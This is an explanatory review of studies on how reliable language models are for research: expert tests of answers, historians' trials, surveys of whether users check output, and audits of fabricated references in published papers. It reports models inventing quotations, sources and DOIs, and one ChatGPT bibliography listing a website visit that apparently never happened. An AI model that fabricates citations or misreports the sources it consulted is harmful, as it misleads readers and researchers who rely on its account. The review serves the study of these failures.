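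The error rates are out of date. Mixtral was small and old by 2026, was given selected sentences instead of whole papers, and could not process figures. Even so, invented content accounted for at most about 15% of the errors on any type of question. Wrong and incomplete answers were far more common. One scientist found the incomplete ones especially worrying, because someone who hasn't read the paper can't tell that the answer leaves out a section of it.

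### A field without a settled theory

The scientists in Martin-Boyle's study knew how they had tested a microphone, but *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which experts disagree: copper-based ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists discovered them in 1986 and still can't agree on why they work. A panel of twelve specialists wrote 67 questions. Without knowing which system had written each answer, panel members graded answers from six systems for balance, completeness, brevity and evidence.

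All six systems did well on a question whose answer was a definite number. They did much worse when asked for the evidence behind one theory. The panel of specialists had listed ten lines of evidence, and the best answers covered only a few. Because the systems searched for matching words, they missed relevant experiments when the papers didn't name the theory. A physicist would have known that those experiments were connected to it.

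The systems sometimes misrepresented a claim's standing in the field. Some answers cited early evidence for one type of electron pairing without mentioning later work that had revised it, even though that work was in the collection of papers. A reader who looked up the early experiment would have found that it supported the claim. The specialists also found that the systems presented speculation as consensus, usually in an authoritative tone.

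Google's NotebookLM, working from 1,726 experimental papers, got the best marks for balance, completeness and evidence. Guo and colleagues credit the choice of papers, but they had also instructed NotebookLM to summarise the main competing views. A second system that used the same papers did less well, so the instruction may explain part of the gain. Several of the researchers work at Google, though blind marking leaves less room for favouritism. The marks cover only first answers, and several specialists reported getting better ones by asking follow-up questions. The systems dated from December 2024, and the researchers say the results are no longer current.

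### Tests by a lexicographer and by historians

A lexicographer found cruder errors in a May 2025 test, described in the Wordorigins post *I asked ChatGPT…*. The lexicographer asked ChatGPT's research tool two questions after drafting entries on both but before publishing them, so the tool could not have copied the answers.

Nearly everything ChatGPT wrote about the word "firework" was wrong. It dated the word to 1575 and said that it first meant a display, but the *Oxford English Dictionary* has a quotation from 1528, and the word originally meant military explosives. ChatGPT attributed quotations to George Puttenham and John Milton that are not in their books, and cited a military treatise of 1625 that does not seem to exist. Its bibliography listed a visit to the dictionary's website that day, which evidently never happened.

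On "agree to disagree", the answer was nearly right. It gave the earliest date as 1608, while the lexicographer had found 1601, and it did not repeat the common mistake of crediting John Wesley with coining the phrase. The lexicographer's explanation is that people have written a lot online about the phrase and little about the word "firework". The tool may also have written the "firework" answer without searching, since the printed version links only to the dictionary's home page, while the answer about the phrase links to several web pages.

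The expert marking the answers also made a mistake when correcting the date of Puttenham's book. The post changes it from 1691 to 1689, but ChatGPT had written 1591 in the text and 1589 in the notes, and 1589 is right. The expert's correction is therefore a century too late, though this doesn't change the verdict on the answer. Readers can catch the mistake only because the post reproduces both answers in full.

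The lexicographer acknowledges that two questions make a very small test. Historians who tried similar tools in the same year thought better of them. Res Obscura's *The leading AI models are now good historians*, written when OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model, reports that requests for further reading no longer produced invented sources. Blevins's *Generative AI and History in 2025* dates that change later, to 2025. In September of that year, Blevins asked ChatGPT's research tool for an essay on scholarship about the American state in the American West, Blevins's own field. The tool wrote 7,000 words in six minutes, with no invented citations and no glaring mistakes. Blevins judged the essay better in some respects than any such essay they had written as a doctoral student.

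The references were real but often indirect. For an article by the historian William Novak, the tool cited a blog post excerpting another post, which summarised a journal round table on the article. The tool couldn't get past the journals' paywalls. Blevins still found the summary accurate, but a reader who clicked the link could have checked the essay only against a secondhand account of Novak's article.

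By 2026, a historian could find a model useful as a critic. In *How Do We Talk about LLMs?*, Clifford (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable why the Labour Group won the 1898 election in West Ham, on the edge of London. Clifford's own book gives much of the credit to a water shortage. Fable gave the standard account, based on new trade unions, the strikes of 1889 and municipal socialism. It also suggested that the environment had played a part, but named flooding instead of drought.

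Clifford then gave the model the book. Within minutes it produced a summary of the argument and an objection that no reviewer had made. The objection was that West Ham might have been following the rest of London, where a party campaigning for public control of gas and water had won the County Council election in March 1898, five months before the shortage began. Clifford still defends the argument, but now claims only that the shortage explains why water mattered so much in West Ham, not why public ownership was popular.

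### Marking history without an answer key

Fable's first answer missed Clifford's main argument, but it wasn't clearly wrong. Another historian might accept the standard account and consider the water shortage a useful addition to it. An engineer who writes a paper is the authority on how the team tested its microphones, while a historian is the authority on what their own book argues but not on why people voted as they did in 1898. Scholars who grade answers about their own work can easily treat their thesis as the right answer.

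History has no answer key, partly because two readings can fit the same documents, and a good answer may have to explain both. Another reason is that many documents exist only on paper. Sometimes only one living person has read the relevant box, so nobody else can check an answer that depends on it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested only scientists and engineers, and suggest that humanities scholars might need extra error types, such as anachronistic interpretation.

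Some questions are best answered by describing a dispute. Clifford asked six models how increasing violence on cotton plantations had helped to modernise the American economy. The question presupposes an argument by the historian Edward Baptist. Most of the models, including Gemini Pro 3.1, summarised that argument as settled fact. Claude Fable 5.1 called it contested at the outset, then described the challenge from Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode. One deliberately loaded question can't show how often Fable does this, but Clifford published all six answers, so other historians can judge them.

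Durante (2025), in *Reliability of AIs for historical research*, gave several questions to six AI services. Their average score was 83% for explaining Chladni figures, the patterns that sand forms on a vibrating plate, but 52% for the significance of the Proclamation of 1763 and 44% for the five most important political events in Europe in the 1790s. Models may well be worse at judgement than at facts, but the last score partly measures how far the services shared Durante's view of the decade, since there is no agreed list of the five most important events. Durante also admits to lowering the standard along the way by giving credit for incorrect answers that offered a useful lead.

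In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several models' answers over three rounds. The evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency, and as the tasks became denser, they relied more on how well an answer read.

Benchmarks avoid such drift by fixing the answers or the marking scheme in advance, but their results depend heavily on what their makers choose to ask. Hutchinson (2026), in *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, compared five history benchmarks and found that scores fell sharply when the questions could not have been in the models' training text, when they covered global rather than Western history, and when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one.

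Models have scored very differently on two multiple-choice tests of history. *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, by the Polish history institute IH PAN, reports that the best models of late 2024 scored over 90% on the history questions in MMLU, a general test for models. GPT-4 Turbo, also from 2024, scored 53% on Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, which has 36,577 questions about societies around the world. Each question asks whether a society had some feature, and the options are present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent, so guessing would give 25%. The correct answer depends partly on how good the evidence is, and specialists may not always agree on what counts as inferred.

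The hardest of these tests, from *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), asks for written answers. Historians working with the researchers wrote 400 questions about the examinations that selected China's officials for some 1,300 years. For each question, they listed the points a good answer should contain, about 27 on average. An answer's score is the weighted total of the points it makes, minus penalties for serious faults, as a share of the total available. On the three main tasks, which covered terms, facts and reasoning, the best of 18 models scored 28%, Gemini 3 Pro 27%, and GPT-5.2 11%, or 14% in its reasoning mode.

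A score of 27% can reflect missing material as well as false statements. Gemini met about a quarter of the criteria for organising facts, but incurred even the most common penalties only about 5% of the time. If the penalties caught most false statements, its answers were mainly incomplete. About 20 history professors and doctoral students also took part in a comparison. The leading models were competitive with them on reasoning, but in defining terms and setting out facts they were far behind historians who could consult books. People usually expect nearly the reverse, and the result suggests that some of the low marks for reasoning reflect a demanding marking scheme.

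A model, DeepSeek-R1, marked the answers, and its scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the historians'. A version of DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the 18 models tested, and it came second. To keep the marking stable, Gao and colleagues removed questions that were too contested for the historians to set fixed criteria. Even so, the models were weakest at combining conflicting viewpoints, where most of them met between 2% and 12% of the criteria. Those criteria made up less than 1% of the total, so a model could improve greatly on this test and still handle disputes poorly.

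### Old handwriting

Anyone who can read the handwriting can check a transcription against the page. Newer models transcribe much more accurately than earlier ones. *Gemini as Transcriber?* reports a historian's tests on English documents from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11% of words wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 4% wrong. Significant errors fell from 4% to 1%.

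Blevins describes one of that historian's examples, from the 1758 ledger of a merchant in Albany, New York. An entry for a loaf of sugar has the figures "145 @1/4 0 19 1". Gemini 3 worked out that 145 meant 14 pounds 5 ounces. A reader who knows no palaeography can check this with arithmetic. At 1 shilling and 4 pence a pound, that much sugar costs 229 pence, or 19 shillings and a penny, which is the total in the ledger.

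Most lines in old documents don't contain a sum that readers can use to check the transcription. *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs* (Levchenko 2025) tested 11 models on 1,030 pages of eighteenth-century Russian books and found that the models tended to modernise the text. A modernised word looks more natural to most readers than the original, so they are unlikely to notice the change unless they go back to the page.

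## Surveys of what users say they check

Most users just want an answer from a model, whereas specialists who test one on their own subject are looking for its mistakes. Nobody records whether these other users check the answers, but several research teams and publishers have asked them. The share who say they check ranges from under half to more than nine in ten, depending on the respondents and the wording of the question.

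### The American public in May 2025

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. The sample matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Three of the five researchers work at Google, which sells language models, and the other two work at the Ad Council Research Institute.

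About 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11% found its results very trustworthy. About a fifth thought it often says things that experts wouldn't agree with.

The researchers asked an open question about whether people check results, and if so why and how. They received 951 replies, almost exactly the number of respondents who said they used generative AI, and 890 were usable. Of these, 669 (75%) said they checked at least some of the time, though only 117 (13%) said they always checked. Another 216 (24%) said they rarely or never checked.

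Somebody who sometimes checks answers may still leave most of them unchecked. If three quarters of users each checked one answer in five, and everyone asked the same number of questions, 85% of answers would go unchecked. The survey also predates today's models, and Kelley and colleagues note that people may become less inclined to check as mistakes become rarer, or more inclined as mistakes become subtler.

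Respondents also marked up sample notices like those that appear beside a chatbot's answers. They liked reminders to verify results, though some wanted to know how to do so. They disliked statements that AI makes mistakes, so the researchers advise developers not to keep repeating general warnings. This advice suits a company that sells AI, but the experiments with lay readers also found that such warnings did little.

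### Reasons for checking and for not checking

People told Kelley and colleagues that they checked because they had seen mistakes before, because their employer required it, or because an error would make them look stupid. Common reasons for not checking were that the task was unimportant, that they trusted the tool, or that checking would use up the time they were trying to save. A few had checked at first and stopped once they came to trust the answers, which is sensible only if their earlier checks caught the errors.

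Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people similar questions in December 2024 and January 2025. Nearly all were in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. They were recruited through the researchers' university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample is less representative than the American one. Among those who used language models, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

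A quarter of participants said they checked according to how much a mistake would matter to them. One trusted ChatGPT completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but verified anything that had to be correct, such as material for a university essay. This fits the rule that a check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents outweighs the time and effort it takes.

In the American survey, 99 respondents (11%) said they checked answers that seemed suspicious or contradicted what they knew. If only one error in five looks odd to a reader, this habit can catch at most a fifth of the errors, however carefully the reader checks. Most participants who reported hallucinations to Ryser and colleagues recognised them by the poor quality of the content, so they may have missed others that were better written.

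Ryser and colleagues conclude that lack of expertise and knowledge of the subject was the main reason people didn't check. This is plausible, since a lay reader's check often catches too little to be worth the effort. But only about six participants (3%) explained why they didn't check. Ryser and colleagues quote two of them. One had thought ChatGPT was reputable, and the other assumed its information came from valid Google sources. Both had misunderstood the chatbot, and neither said the subject was too difficult to check.

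Another participant described nearly the opposite habit, and was more likely to check an answer the less they could judge it from their own knowledge. Not knowing a subject can therefore be a reason to check, if users realize they don't know it. A student told researchers in China that they had accepted a wrong answer about tax law, which was unfamiliar to them, and had concluded that judging such answers requires understanding the field.

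### Academics

The largest recent survey of academics is Springer Nature's, from March 2026, which covered 10,480 researchers in 12 disciplines and 117 countries or economies. The announcement, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports how often they use AI but not how often they check its answers. About 48% of those with less than three years' experience often used it to gather information and to improve or edit papers, compared with about 34% of those with 20 years or more. If newer researchers know less of the literature, the most frequent users are also less able to notice what an answer leaves out.

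Disciplines differ more clearly in whether researchers disclose their use of AI than in whether they check its output. Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl (2026), in *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge*, describe a 2025 survey of 1,017 researchers in which a third had never disclosed their use of AI when submitting or publishing work. In medicine, only 9% never disclosed it and 70% always did. Mathematicians were more likely than others to say they did not plan to use AI at all. Disclosure helps readers decide what to check but doesn't show that the author checked anything.

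Surveys that do ask researchers about checking are smaller. Knowledgespeak, a trade news service, reports a survey of more than 400 professionals in universities, drug companies and other organisations. Of these, 52% said they always verified AI output and 31% said they verified most of it. *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 457 software engineering researchers, who used AI mainly for writing and the early stages of a project. They emphasised human oversight and verification as protection against errors, but this shows what they think people should do, which may differ from their own habits.

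Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked separately whether people check that a reference exists and whether they check that it supports the claim. Their survey had 94 valid responses, mostly from people in AI and computer security, and nearly two thirds of respondents had published five papers or fewer. Of 75 who used AI, 65 (86.7%) said they always looked up a perfect-looking reference from an AI tool. But only 48 of 84 respondents (57.1%) said they always confirmed that a cited paper contained the claim they attributed to it.

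The second question covered all references, including those people had found themselves, so the gap doesn't only reflect how people treat AI answers. It still suggests that even researchers do the easy check more consistently than the one that requires reading. Thirteen of the 75 AI users had cited an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text. Thirty-eight of the 84 would cite a paper from its abstract or title if they couldn't get the full text.

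### Researchers who program

Code differs from most scholarly answers because a user can run it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports on a survey of researchers who write code, almost all in the United States. Each described one recent task and how they had decided whether the AI's work was acceptable. The team sorted 506 of these accounts, which date from July and August 2025.

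Just over half (52.8%) mentioned running the code. Far fewer mentioned looking at its output (22.5%) or reading the code (19.4%), and only 7.5% compared the result with a known one. Code can run without an error and still be wrong, for example if it silently drops a tenth of the patients from a dataset. One researcher avoided this problem by making two small data files with obvious right answers and running the code on those.

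More experienced programmers did not report more checking methods, or noticeably different ones. They were more confident in their ability to judge the output, but confidence wasn't reliably related to the methods people used. It was more closely related to their trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. A researcher's stated confidence in AI-written code is therefore a poor guide to how they checked it.

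### Which methods are checks

Asked how they check, people describe very different activities. The table sorts the main ones under the four checks.

| What people say they do | Which check it makes |
|---|---|
| Open the link or search for the paper | Existence |
| Compare the answer with the source it cites | Support |
| Redo a calculation, read code line by line, or try it on data with a known result | Soundness |
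| Run code to see whether it stops with an error | A small part of soundness |
| Look for the claim in a textbook or on other websites | Standing, in part |
| Ask a supervisor or colleague | Standing, and any other check that person makes |
| Ask the same model again, or ask it to explain | None |
| Ask another model | None |
| Go by gut feeling | None |

Looking at other sources, often through a web search, was the most common specific method in the American survey, mentioned by 226 of the 890 respondents (25%). Finding the same claim elsewhere is some evidence that people accept it, but one website may have copied another, and a search for agreement can easily miss a later refutation. Finding the claim elsewhere also doesn't show whether the source the model cited supports it.

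In an interview for Fan and Liu's survey, *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), one student described starting to ask for a link to each paper, and checking that the paper existed, after encountering fabricated references. That student would catch an invented paper but could still accept a real one that didn't support the model's answer. Another student went back to the original sources. A graduate student quoted in *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (2026) recommended comparing chatbots' summaries with the studies they describe, and a classmate advised checking measurements carefully even after giving the model the source of the data.

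Citations make these checks possible, but people may find the citation itself reassuring. In an Elsevier survey described in *Researchers have their say on what research integrity means*, 59% of researchers said they trust AI tools more when the tools cite references automatically, which is reasonable if they open the references.

Some users check an answer by asking the model again, without leaving the conversation. Six of the AI users in the survey by Xu and colleagues said they asked AI tools whether a paper exists, as the American lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real. In 14 of the coding accounts (2.8%), researchers had asked the tool to explain its code. An explanation can give users something to check, as it did for people answering law-school admission questions, but they still have to work through it.

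One student Fan and Liu interviewed treated agreement between AI responses as a check, and an astronomy student recommended having models cross-check one another. Only two of the 506 coding accounts mentioned a second AI tool. A second model may catch some errors, and tests with known answers can measure how often. But a user who only sees that two answers match has not opened a source or followed an argument.

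Gut feeling is harder to classify because it means different things in different people. Participants in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), who thought aloud as they worked, relied on gut feeling to judge AI output against their own professional history. In a specialist, that may be a fast standing check made from memory. In a lay reader, it is mostly a reaction to how the answer reads, which the experiments showed reveals little. O'Brien and colleagues put domain knowledge and intuition into one category, which made up 11.1% of the accounts, so their figures can't separate the two.

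Ryser and colleagues recommend using intuition when verification isn't feasible, although they warn that it can create false confidence. Little is lost when intuition leads a user to look more closely at an odd answer, but it is much less useful as a reason to accept an answer that seems fine.

### Why people may overstate their checking

Most people know they ought to check AI output, and survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good. The wording of a question can strengthen this tendency. Fan and Liu asked 313 students in China to agree or disagree with statements about responsible use, and 91.6% agreed that they verified AI output. Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026) reports a King's College London survey in which less than half of students said they regularly checked. The two surveys covered different students,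 but it is also easier to agree that one verifies output than to claim to do it regularly.

Some participants in the German-language study also contradicted themselves, saying they always verified output and then admitting that they relied on AI summaries without checking them. This may have been an honest mistake, because a person can think of "output" as facts and figures and forget about summaries.

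Xu and colleagues suspect the same bias in their own results, but their main example is weak. They compare the 86.7% who said they always look up AI references with the 41.5% who said they had at some time copied a BibTeX entry (a block of formatted publication details) from the internet without checking it. Both answers could be true of the same person, who might find every paper in Google Scholar and then copy the details without reading them.

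Records of behaviour are more informative than surveys. In the small pilot that linked answers to sources, participants didn't open most of the sources when the answer expressed no uncertainty, even though they were taking part in a study. Some published papers cite works that don't exist, which a basic check would have revealed.

Self-reports can also leave checks out. O'Brien and colleagues counted only what people wrote, so if someone who wrote "I ran it" had also compared the output with an earlier result, the comparison would not have been counted. The number of people who claim to check is probably higher than the number who do, but the counts for particular methods may be too low.

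## Audits of published papers for false references

When researchers don't look up every reference, an invented one may remain in the published paper, where anyone can find it. Saying in a survey that they look up every reference doesn't prove that they do. Checking whether a reference exists takes no knowledge of the subject, so a program can search for millions of titles. Researchers who have opened a source sometimes get its year or page numbers wrong, but they rarely cite a title that doesn't exist.

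### From a reference list to a count

A cited work may exist even if an audit fails to find it. The software may have misread the title, or the work may be a government leaflet that no academic catalogue lists. If an audit of 100 million references failed to find 1% of the genuine ones for such reasons, it would wrongly count about a million references as fake.

For *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources were preprint servers, which post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). The fourth was a one-in-ten sample of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

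Their program split each reference into fields and searched for the title in an index built from two large academic catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted close matches, so that a misspelt title would not count as a fake. This step matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers inspected many of the unmatched references by hand and found that most were non-academic sources or had titles that the program had extracted badly. They used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then used it to correct the titles for another search, which left 1.54%. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

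Zhao and colleagues estimated how many of the remaining unmatched references were hallucinated, but did not identify which ones. Some references had gone unmatched even before chatbots existed, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated this share as the ordinary error rate and counted only the excess above it. If 5 references in 1,000 had gone unmatched before and 9 in 1,000 did so now, they would estimate that 4 in 1,000 were hallucinated.

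This method assumes nothing else changed. If authors had started to cite more works that catalogues miss, the excess would have grown even without hallucinated references. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the excess was larger in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers followed the same pattern.

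The method also misses some fakes. A title search doesn't catch a reference that lists the wrong authors for a real paper. The Google Scholar step accepts a title if several papers cite it, so it counts a fake reference as real once several papers have copied it.

### The estimate for 2025

The rate of hallucinated references began to rise in 2023 and rose fastest from the middle of 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The delay may reflect the arrival of tools that search the web and add citations automatically. The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month in the data. It also compares researchers who wrote affected papers with those who wrote similar papers in the same field and period.

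| Source | References hallucinated | Number that month | Last author's papers before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 62.1% fewer |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 62.6% fewer |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 73.2% fewer |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 27.4% fewer |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections would contain 146,932 hallucinated references from 2025 if the trends lasted until the end of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, and that number must have been scaled up from the one-in-ten sample. The total therefore relies on more extrapolation than readers might expect from such an exact figure, though the rise appears in all four collections.

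Most affected papers contain only a few false references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This is most likely because authors accepted a mixture of real and invented suggestions without looking them all up. A reader who checks three references in such a paper will probably find that they are all real.

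Rates of false references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where AI-assisted writing is common. The comparison between fields is rough because the social science figures come from unreviewed drafts on SSRN, while the medical figures come from journal articles. The method also works less well on heavily mathematical papers and has poor coverage of fields that leave titles out of their references.

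Papers by one author or a small team had more hallucinated references than papers by large teams, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list. Authors whose papers had hallucinated references were also less experienced, as the table shows, although by 2025 they were publishing about as much as the others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that beginners know less of the literature and so find fake references harder to spot. That may be part of the explanation, since a specialist can be suspicious of an unfamiliar paper in their own subfield. But a beginner can search for a title online as easily as a professor can. Newer researchers also use AI more, according to Springer Nature's survey, and the effects of greater use and less checking can't be separated in the audit data.

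Real researchers named on hallucinated references had published 68.8% more than those named on comparable real references. A reader who recognises an eminent name may take it as a sign that the paper exists.

Moderators and journals caught few of the fakes. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones, but they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references still got through. Moderators don't set out to check reference lists, so the fakes they did stop were in papers they rejected for other faults.

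To test whether journals catch false references, the researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The test includes only preprints that a journal eventually published, so it doesn't measure how often journals rejected papers with such references. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of biomedical journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, with no steady trend in between.

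### The *Lancet* audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the other large audit as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Reports give different numbers of references because they describe different stages of the work. According to HealthDay (2026), the team extracted 125.6 million references from 2,471,758 papers dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026 in PubMed Central's open-access collection. They checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number that the US medical database gives each paper, and excluded the other 23%.

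CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how Topaz and colleagues checked references. For each reference, a program fetched the record for its identifier and compared it with the details given. If the two didn't match, a series of filters removed likely false alarms, and the program searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Topaz and colleagues classified a work as fabricated if it appeared in none of the four. If the work existed but the reference gave the wrong identifier, they recorded an ordinary reference error.

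In one audit, a detection system flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The system's precision was 91%, so about 360 of those references would be false alarms.

In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and among papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Fabricated references per 10,000 papers increased from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

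Of the affected papers, 91% had one or two fabricated references, and the other 246 had three or more. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated, though they fitted the narrow topic and named real urologists. In another case, two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, which contained 15 fabricated references in total. This looks more like the work of a paper mill (a business that sells manuscripts) than carelessness. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the audit could not determine the cause of the fabrications.

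Review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers, 16.7 per 10,000 papers against 10.6. This matters because clinicians and guideline writers rely on reviews. But reviews usually have much longer reference lists, which give fake references more chances to get in, so the figures don't show that review writers are less careful with each reference.

Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 on which they had. Some of the others were only weeks or months old by then, and publishers may not have known about the false references, so the figure is better evidence of how rarely anyone notices them than of how publishers respond when told.

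The two large audits give very different rates for biomedicine. The *Lancet* audit verified about 39 references per paper, so its rate of 51.3 fake references per 10,000 papers works out to about one reference in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is one in 370, about twenty times as high.

Most of the difference probably comes from the identifiers. An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so the *Lancet* audit could include it only if a person or program had given it another paper's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) makes this point and suspects that most of the blatant fakes are in the excluded 23%. The reader also reports finding over 300 suspicious articles by searching reference lists for papers by "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". Topaz and colleagues also did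 not estimate what share of the fabricated references their system missed. Their count is almost certainly too low, but it is hard to say by how much because Zhao and colleagues' excess may include some real works that the catalogues lack.

### Audits with checking by hand

Smaller audits can check each suspicious reference. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three leading computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. The researchers then searched for the flagged works themselves and confirmed a nonexistent reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The other nine in ten flagged papers were false alarms, mostly because the software had misread something. Many people who publish at these conferences work on language models and presumably know that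 the models invent references.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked research on teaching computing for false references. They started with 113,588 references in papers published since 2021, narrowed them to 464 candidates and confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. All 14 papers dated from 2025 or 2026, which is some evidence that the false references were not just the result of ordinary carelessness.

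Thirteen of the 30 references were entirely invented. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors, and in one case the false authors were all prominent people in the field. A search by title alone would not have caught any of the 17. Zhao and colleagues think that such hybrids are few compared with the fakes they counted. Hybrids made up more than half of these 30 references, however, although Denny and colleagues had deliberately looked for titles with the wrong authors.

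A fabricated citation can include a DOI, the standard identifier for academic papers, that links to a real article, so checking a citation requires comparing its details with those of the linked article. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders, and 35 of its 176 citations were fabricated. The model supplied DOIs for 33 of the fabricated citations, and 21 of these led to real but unrelated articles. Fabrication was rarer for major depression (6%) than for binge eating disorder (28%) or body dysmorphic disorder (29%), as would be expected if models fabricate more on topics with less coverage in their training data.

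A Google Scholar entry isn't reliable evidence that a paper exists either. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for a paper supposedly presented at one of the conferences they studied. No such paper existed, but other papers had cited it. An author could therefore copy a fabricated reference from Google Scholar without using a chatbot, and a reader who searched for it there would seem to confirm it. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries had multiplied since 2024. A safer check is to find the paper itself on the publisher's or conference's website.

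### Real sources that don't support the claim

AI research assistants that search before they answer now invent few references, at least in medicine. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models unsolved biomedical questions and ten tools for searching medical databases. Of the 4,863 citations the models produced, about 35 (0.7%) pointed to no existing source.

A language model then read the title and abstract of each real source and judged that 15.9% did not support the claim they were cited for. A second model, from another company, judged that 10.6% did not. By either figure, unsupportive citations outnumbered invented ones by more than 12 to 1. In one example, a model correctly reported how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked but cited a study of eyes.

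Anyone who opened that link would see the mistake at once, but other failures are harder to see. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with links. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. This kind of citation, a real source on the right subject that doesn't settle the question, misled the dermatologists.

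The proportion of supported claims fell when the models searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the proportion fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources to combine. A longer search may therefore make each citation less dependable.

The method probably makes some answers look worse than they are. The program applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage without its own link, including sentences the source may not have been meant to support. A language model made the judgements, and the researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of them to calibrate the model.

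*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025), an earlier test, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across AI search engines and research assistants. Jeong's results look much better, but mainly because Jeong counted partial support separately. The first judge found partial support for 46.7% of the real citations and full support for only 37.4%. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether partial support counts as support. Human readers may also be more lenient than the models, since non-experts who checked a sample for Jeong flagged fewer citations.

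General web links fail the existence check more often than medical references do. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from older models and found that 5% to 18% did not open. To separate invented addresses from pages that had disappeared, they searched the Wayback Machine, a web archive, and found no copies for 3% to 13% of all links. They call these rates lower bounds, but a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented. In a second set of questions written by experts, the share of dead links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

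### Errors that no audit counts

None of the audits looked for wrong claims that cite real papers. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that fabricated references are the "tip of the iceberg" and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are the bigger problem. Zhao and colleagues think that real references cited for claims they don't make are more common than invented ones.

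Multiplying the number of fabricated references by the ratio in Jeong's test would not give a reliable estimate of how many misleading ones are in print. Authors who keep a model's references may correct some of them, and many of the fakes in journals came from systems unlike those Jeong tested. People also misquoted sources long before chatbots existed. CIDRAP cites systematic reviews that found some kind of error in about one in four references in medical journals. An audit of whether sources support the claims that cite them would need a comparison with older papers, like the one Zhao and colleagues had for whether references exist, and somebody would have to read the sources.

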